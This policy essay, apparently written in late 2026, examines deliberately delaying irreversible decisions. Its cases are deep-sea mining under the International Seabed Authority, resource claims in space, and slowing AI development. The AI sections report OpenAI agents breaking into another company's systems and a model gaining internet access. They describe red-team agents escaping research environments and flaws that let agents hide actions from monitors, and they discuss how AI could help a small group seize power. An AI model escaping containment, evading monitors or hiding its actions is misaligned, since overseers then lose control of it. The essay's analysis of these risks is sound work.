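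In June 2021 Nauru, an island nation of about 12,000 people, became the first country to use the two-year rule. It acted for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm then planning to list its shares, according to Engineering News' *Pacific island of Nauru sets two-year deadline for deep-sea mining rules*. Alam (2021), in *Letter dated 30 June 2021 from the President of the Council*, passed on the reasons of Nauru's president, who wrote that the rules were nearly complete after more than seven years of talks and that the world needed the metals for clean energy. Earlier mining on land, mostly by colonial powers, had left over 80% of his island uninhabitable, and he wanted developing countries to benefit this time.

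With a rule like this, some member is almost certain to force the date, and the others can't prevent it, however many of them would rather wait. The Authority has more than 170 members. If each independently had only a 1% chance of using the rule in any year, the chance that at least one would use it that year would be 82%.

Even so, Nauru got less than it had hoped for. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without any rules in place. Twelve days later the council of the International Seabed Authority (2023) repeated that nobody should mine commercially without rules, and put off deciding what it would do if an application arrived. No company applied, perhaps less because of the council's decision than because applicants would have had to raise a lot of money for a mine whose legal basis most governments might reject.

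Meanwhile, opposition to seabed mining grew, and by July 2026, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). In a speech quoted in the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition's *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action* (2025), President Surangel Whipps of Palau complained that "artificial deadlines" were forcing members to write rules despite scientific uncertainty.

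The case for a pause depends on people learning more during it, but the delay has discouraged some of the research. The head of the Authority's technical commission reported in July 2026 that many companies were spending far less on exploration than they had planned, which the companies blamed on the lack of mining rules. These companies do much of the research on the areas they hope to mine, and they have less reason to pay for it if they may never be allowed to start. A longer pause would probably need public money for research, or it might end with most of the same questions unanswered.

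A pause on mining would also need a standard for judging when scientists had learned enough. Vanuatu asked the Authority's members to identify the most important gaps in knowledge and discuss how to judge whether the evidence was adequate. The members welcomed the idea but reached no consensus. Without such a standard, supporters of mining have reason to suspect that the pause would never end and are more likely to look for a way round it.

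The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and a 1980 law allows it to license American companies to mine the international seabed. Congress meant the law to serve only until the convention was ready. In April 2025, President Trump told officials to speed up these licences, partly to counter China's influence over seabed minerals (White House, *Executive Order 14285*, 2025). He also asked them to report on whether countries could share the benefits.

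The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the scheme, changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company can apply to explore and to mine at the same time. The next day an American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied to mine 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its earlier plan, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of this area is covered by exploration contracts that the Authority gave to the firm's other subsidiaries, including the one sponsored by Nauru. Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría found that in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas that companies hold or want under American law already equal about half of what the Authority has allocated in 25 years.

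As of mid-November 2026, NOAA had not granted a mining permit. It accepted The Metals Company's application as complete in an August notice, *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), and now expects to decide on it by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That decision would only settle whether to certify the application, and an environmental review would come next, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company hopes to have its permit by the end of March 2027. Conservation groups have sued NOAA for certifying a separate application to explore, arguing in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the agency withheld documents from the public.

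NOAA holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which any country may exercise with reasonable regard for others. Its spokeswoman told Alberts and Alegría that critics have had 46 years, since the 1980 law, to study the matter. The International Seabed Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, says that mining without the Authority's approval would violate international law. In July 2026 the Authority's members discussed asking an international tribunal for an opinion but couldn't agree on whether to request one or what to ask.

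The American route makes waiting riskier for other countries. When every company had to go through the Authority, no country lost its place by waiting. If American companies can take the best areas first, a government that supports a pause may leave the nodules to others without protecting the seabed. One participant in the July meeting predicted overlapping claims and a race to the bottom on environmental standards.

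The rush may be premature even for those who want to mine. PJ Media, which supports the project, notes that The Metals Company has not finished its commercial collection system or secured plants to process the metal. A few more years of study would do little harm if nobody is ready to mine. The companies' hurry makes more sense as an attempt to get legal rights while a friendly government is offering them. PJ Media also quotes a stock promotion, published on 17 November, that urged Trump to approve the project before the new Congress meets.

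### Space: a delay nobody has had much reason to break

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other body in space as territory, by use, occupation or any other means. But it leaves open whether a company can mine an asteroid and own what it extracts. The Moon Agreement of 1979 requires its members to set up an international regime for such mining once it is about to become feasible. The United States, Russia and China never joined that agreement.

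Some countries have since decided for themselves whether resources extracted in space can be owned. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract there, while stating that it claimed no territory in space. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Under the Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, extracting resources doesn't in itself count as claiming territory. More than 50 countries have now signed, though not China or Russia. The Accords also provide for temporary "safety zones" around a country's operations, which countries could use to reserve the best sites if the zones last long enough.

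Supporters of these laws often compare space to the high seas, where fishers own their catch but not the water. The comparison works for a few tonnes of ice from the Moon, but less well for a company that dismantles a whole asteroid, because the asteroid to which the treaty protects everyone's access would no longer exist.

MacAskill proposes delaying large-scale claims of this kind in his essay for Forethought. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured a millionth of it would have a thousand times as much as the whole planet receives. MacAskill worries that a country or company with a brief technological lead could use such resources to outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, where the first allocation could be more or less permanent.

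Governments could impose the delay by banning certain uses, limiting how much anyone may take, or requiring international approval for each claim. They could also agree on rules that would take effect only under certain conditions, for example once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of the Earth's. Countries might accept such a rule more easily than an immediate ban because it would restrict nobody today.

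MacAskill thinks this is a good time to act because few people are paying attention. Governments don't expect rapid expansion into space within the next 10 to 30 years, so they have little reason to fight over the terms. A clause in a new space law making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement might meet little resistance. Once governments realise that large-scale settlement is coming, they may have only a few years before it happens. But a rule adopted because nobody cared about it may not survive once governments start to care. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice.

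The losses from the delay would depend on what it covered. If it covered only other galaxies, they would be very small on an impersonal view. The expansion of the universe puts a few more galaxies out of reach every year, but a thousand years of waiting would lose less than a millionth of the billions that are reachable now. Delaying work closer to Earth could deprive people alive today of cheaper energy and metals. It could also postpone an independent settlement on another planet, which might one day help humanity survive a disaster on Earth. A limit on very large claims would still allow most of these benefits.

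The most serious objection to a ban on expanding in space is that the countries that obey it would give control of the future to one that breaks it. Suppose only one country keeps expanding, and its space industry starts at 1% of the size of the rest of the world's economy. If that industry doubles every year and the other countries' economies don't grow, it will be as large as all of them combined within seven years.

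Countries could reduce this danger by agreeing that the limits end for everyone as soon as one country exceeds them. Launches and large structures in space are hard to hide, so the others should have some warning. But the threat of ending the limits deters a country only if the others could catch up with it. If the United States comes to hold around 99% of the world's launch capacity, as Parrack and Davidson thought it soon might, it would have little to fear from a race with everyone else. The agreement would then depend on American restraint, much as the fate of the smallpox virus depends on the two countries that keep it.

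Governments could also follow Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty and agree that nothing anyone does in space during the delay will count towards a later claim. This would remove the reason to stake claims early, but it would do less to stop countries from taking the resources themselves. A research station in Antarctica doesn't make its owner much more powerful, whereas a country that captured a thousand times the sunlight reaching Earth might not care whether anyone recognised its claim.

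MacAskill himself thinks the world probably won't choose to delay, so he also wants people to work out how to divide space more fairly, including what to leave for future generations and how much to set aside as nature reserves. An agreement on shares, like the deal Moorhouse proposes between the United States and China, would have to come before one country was far enough ahead to refuse.

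## Slowing AI development to postpone many decisions at once

Governments postponed their decisions about smallpox, Antarctica, the seabed and space one at a time. During an intelligence explosion they might not be able to, because within a few years people might have to decide who controls the most capable AI, whether AI systems have rights, how to divide space and which laws machines may enforce. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay on how to make the future better that slowing the explosion could delay many of these decisions at once and give people more time to understand what was happening.

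Institutions can't easily speed up to match faster AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Intelsat's members took about four years to negotiate permanent terms and bring them into force. In that time, an economy that doubled every six months, a case MacAskill discusses, would grow 256-fold, compared with fourfold if it doubled every two years.

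Slowing AI development would postpone only the decisions that AI forces on people. It would also delay AI tools that might help them decide well, and the medical benefits that Bostrom includes in his timing model.

MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would want to slow a very rapid explosion, because people who already hold power have little reason to risk a new order. But a country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. Governments would also struggle to enforce limits on software, and better software alone might make AI far more capable.

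### A leader with time to spare

A country that is far enough ahead can slow down without being overtaken. MacAskill suggests that the United States could extend its lead by investing heavily, protecting its models from theft, attracting Chinese researchers and restricting chip exports. It could then slow or stop development at the crucial time without anyone else's agreement. It could also choose not to pool different companies' computers, since pooling would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power. And it could keep humans involved in research decisions, so that AI couldn't speed up its own development without them.

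The American lead over China may be too short for a slowdown. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, he has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, and even one year would use up a twelve-month lead.

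A worse danger of a longer lead is that the leader might use the time to entrench itself. MacAskill cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could help a small group seize power. The group could make AI systems loyal to one person instead of to institutions, hide such loyalties so that nobody could detect them, or keep the best tools for strategy, hacking and weapons design to itself. It might be a company rather than a government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei named AI companies themselves as a serious risk, partly because they control the data centres and have the most expertise.

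MacAskill's remedies include making AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, limiting access to them even for senior executives, and buying military AI from several suppliers. He prefers that several companies in one country, or several democratic countries, share the lead in AI. But companies that are close enough to check each other's power may also race each other, which leaves them no time to slow down. A government could ease this tension by limiting how fast all of them develop AI, as long as it didn't become the entrenched leader itself.

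### Verified agreements and joint projects

Alternatively, China might let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone, in return for a share of the power and benefits and a promise to respect its sovereignty. Each side could track the other's computing power, and perhaps its AI researchers, to check compliance. Like Moorhouse's deal to divide resources, this promise might be unenforceable once the United States had superintelligence.

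The United States and China could instead slow AI development together. MacAskill compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but loses if the other then stops cooperating. The United States could make and keep a pledge to limit how many new power stations it builds each year, and China could do the same.

Such an agreement can work only if each side would notice cheating before it became decisive. Suppose the two countries are equally capable, and one secretly resumes development and doubles its capability every three months. The cheater would be 26% ahead after a month and 16 times as capable after a year. MacAskill expects spies and hackers to uncover cheating quickly. That seems reasonable for power stations and chip factories, but better algorithms may be harder to detect because researchers can develop them without building anything.

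The members of a joint project would have no reason to race each other because they would develop AGI in a single organisation. MacAskill admits that a project including China looks extremely infeasible today, though he notes that Egypt and Israel became partners in the late 1970s after several wars. A joint project without China might still have a larger lead than any one country would, and outsiders might find its promises more believable.

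A joint project also concentrates power. Somebody has to decide whom a superintelligence obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If superintelligence came to do nearly all the world's work, that board could become something like a world government without anyone planning it. The members would therefore need to settle how to divide power within the project before it succeeded.

### Rules that slow progress as a side effect

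Governments could also slow AI with rules they have other reasons to adopt. They could require safety tests for any AI that helps develop AI. They could give AI systems a right to payment for their work, which would make automated research more expensive. MacAskill thinks such rights could be good in themselves if the systems have moral status, and might also give AI less reason to seize power.

Other rules would slow the physical side of an explosion. Governments could limit how many chips or power stations companies build each year, or require people to supervise robots. Inspectors can see factories and power lines, and these also take longer to build than software takes to write.

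Rules of this kind put whoever obeys them at a disadvantage. If one country makes its companies test every system and another doesn't, the second moves ahead. MacAskill thinks such rules would probably need international agreement to be effective, and that checking compliance would be very difficult.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of capability or risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. In February the company rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy incorporates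 MacAskill's first route, since only a company that is well ahead would stop.

In July an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. It bound nobody, but Amodei linked to it when he took up the phrase in September. Between the letter and the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic announced these delays:

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on new models meant for release (August) | Its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and its next model, Astra, showed signs of critical hacking ability | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
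| OpenAI's largest planned training run (August) | The same | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models (September) | A research model had gained limited access to the internet | 11 days | Repairs and security tests |
| Initial training of Anthropic's next model (November) | No incident, but a wish to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Progress that satisfies Anthropic |
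| General release of new Anthropic frontier models (November) | Concern about misuse | No fixed end | Better detection of misuse |

In every case the company that paused could end the pause by itself. OpenAI twice suspended reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August measures, and OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety.

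Amodei's September essay proposed a slower pace of AI development, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the July break-in by OpenAI's agents could have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The essay sets no end date for the slower pace, and Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

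The American government didn't order anyone to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reports that the accord is voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed it because it encouraged steps similar to his own, and he praised a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

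In the November sequel, Amodei asked Congress for a law. The most concrete part of his proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a company could use a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work.

### Whether the pauses postponed anything irreversible

A pause postpones lock-in only if it delays whoever would reach it first. Suppose the leading company is four weeks ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six. The rival then reaches each milestone four weeks later than the leader would have, so the pause postpones lock-in by at most four weeks.

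By this measure, OpenAI's pauses achieved little. The two with a stated length total 25 days. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after announcing the August measures. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reported that some work on Astra stayed on hold for longer, until OpenAI could move it to safer environments. But nothing suggests that other companies slowed down in response.

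Anthropic's delay goes somewhat further because it postpones the start of a new model, and each model now helps to build the next. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Yet the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported that Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in the month he announced the delay. Freedom Bunker reported that Google had also released four frontier models since mid-October.

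Holding back a release could even increase the danger of lock-in. After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If companies did that without slowing research, a few people would have exclusive use of the most powerful AI for longer, which is one of the dangers Davidson and his colleagues describe.

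The waiting period comes closest to postponing many decisions at once, because it slows the process by which AI improves AI. If a company needs four months to build each generation, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only about 12%. If AI cut the building time to two weeks, the same wait would double the cycle to four weeks. Even if building took no time, a company could complete at most 26 generations a year under Anthropic's 14-day rule, and four under a 90-day rule.

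According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, considers the proposed waiting periods too short and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The rule also lets older models keep working during a new model's waiting period, and it slows only Anthropic until it becomes law.

### What the companies learned

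OpenAI used its September pause in training to have AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

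Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

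The September pause was therefore useful despite being short. However, most of what OpenAI reported learning was about how to contain its models. That will help it run the next experiment more safely, but it is little evidence of whether a much more capable model would try to escape.

Amodei thinks researchers would learn more from a longer slowdown now than they would have in 2023, when some people first called for one. The models of that time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers could use a slowdown to experiment on them. On this account, a pause that stopped researchers from running these models would waste much of the time.

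### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research. There is now some evidence for or against several items on the list.

**The pause comes too early.** People may decide that a pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports the worry that an early pause would seem pointless. Nobody paused in 2023, so we can't tell whether people would then refuse a second one. Bostrom also fears that if people ignore a warning and no catastrophe follows, they will trust later warnings less. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. The industry ignored the 2023 calls for a pause, but in 2026 Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal.

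**Development continues elsewhere.** Google's releases during Anthropic's delay are an example, although Google would probably have made them anyway. They show that one company can't stop frontier development by stopping its own work, but they aren't evidence that work moves to less careful developers, which would be worse.

**Enforcement requires too much control.** Companies have imposed every AI pause so far on themselves, so none has tested this. The danger of excessive control grows with the length and reach of a ban, as it does for the long reflection. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who could switch it off.

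If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers may leap ahead when it ends, before society has had a chance to get used to the steps in between. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, the first training run after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it. The 2026 pauses were too short to show whether this would happen, but it is plausible for any long pause that does not restrict chip production.

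A voluntary pause in AI development is more likely to end too soon than to become permanent. The decision on whether to destroy the remaining smallpox stocks has been postponed for decades, but that delay suits the countries that keep them. AI companies lose money and competitive position every week they wait, and all of OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks.

Rules could replace real safety. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project predict that companies will continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", because nobody knows how to reliably measure a model's future dangers. There is already a small sign of this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

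**The push for a pause provokes resistance.** Bostrom fears that talk of slowing down will intensify international competition. Trump's reply and China's hostile reaction both fit that fear, though the two governments also set up their hotline in the same month. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, points to resistance inside the industry, saying that the only federal AI bill Anthropic has supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

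Bostrom also warns that a pause leaves people exposed to existing AI, which more advanced AI might have helped to control. The July break-in makes this credible, since a halt to new training would not have removed the agents responsible. He also worries about military exemptions, cheating on treaties, recession and extremism. Nobody can test most of these concerns until a government imposes a pause.

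### A ban without an end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want much more than a pause. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call on governments to outlaw advanced AI everywhere, along with the computing infrastructure it depends on and research into better algorithms. They propose a treaty of unlimited duration. According to Bostrom, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the transition.

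Their position follows from their belief that superintelligence built with anything like today's knowledge would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, Bostrom's own arithmetic supports them, because a 99% risk is above his 97% threshold for launching now instead of never. Never launching is also the best choice in his model if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it. He and the two authors therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer, and no experiment has settled either question.

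Leaving out an end date also makes sense on their assumptions. Nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough, so a twenty-year ban might expire with the problem still unsolved. Companies could also spend the last few years of the ban preparing to race when it ended. If a ban proves to be a mistake, people can repeal it, while nobody could undo a launch that killed everyone. But the repeal would come too late for those who had died in the meantime from diseases that AI might have cured.

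The breadth of the ban answers two of Bostrom's objections. Developers would have nowhere else to go because the ban is global, and AI capabilities would jump less if it ended because it covers both computers and algorithms. But its breadth is also its greatest weakness, because although inspectors can count data centres, a ban on algorithm research would require governments everywhere to police what scientists study and publish for as long as it lasted. The treaty would also need a standard for deciding when the danger had passed. Without one, it could become permanent by default, or collapse as soon as a powerful country declared the problem solved.

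Amodei calls even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi replies that the first argument applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country, and how Anthropic would find out that it could no longer build AI safely.

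In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Congress, not AI companies, would decide when the pause ended. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill. Even if it became law, the United States would need an agreement with China to achieve the global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.
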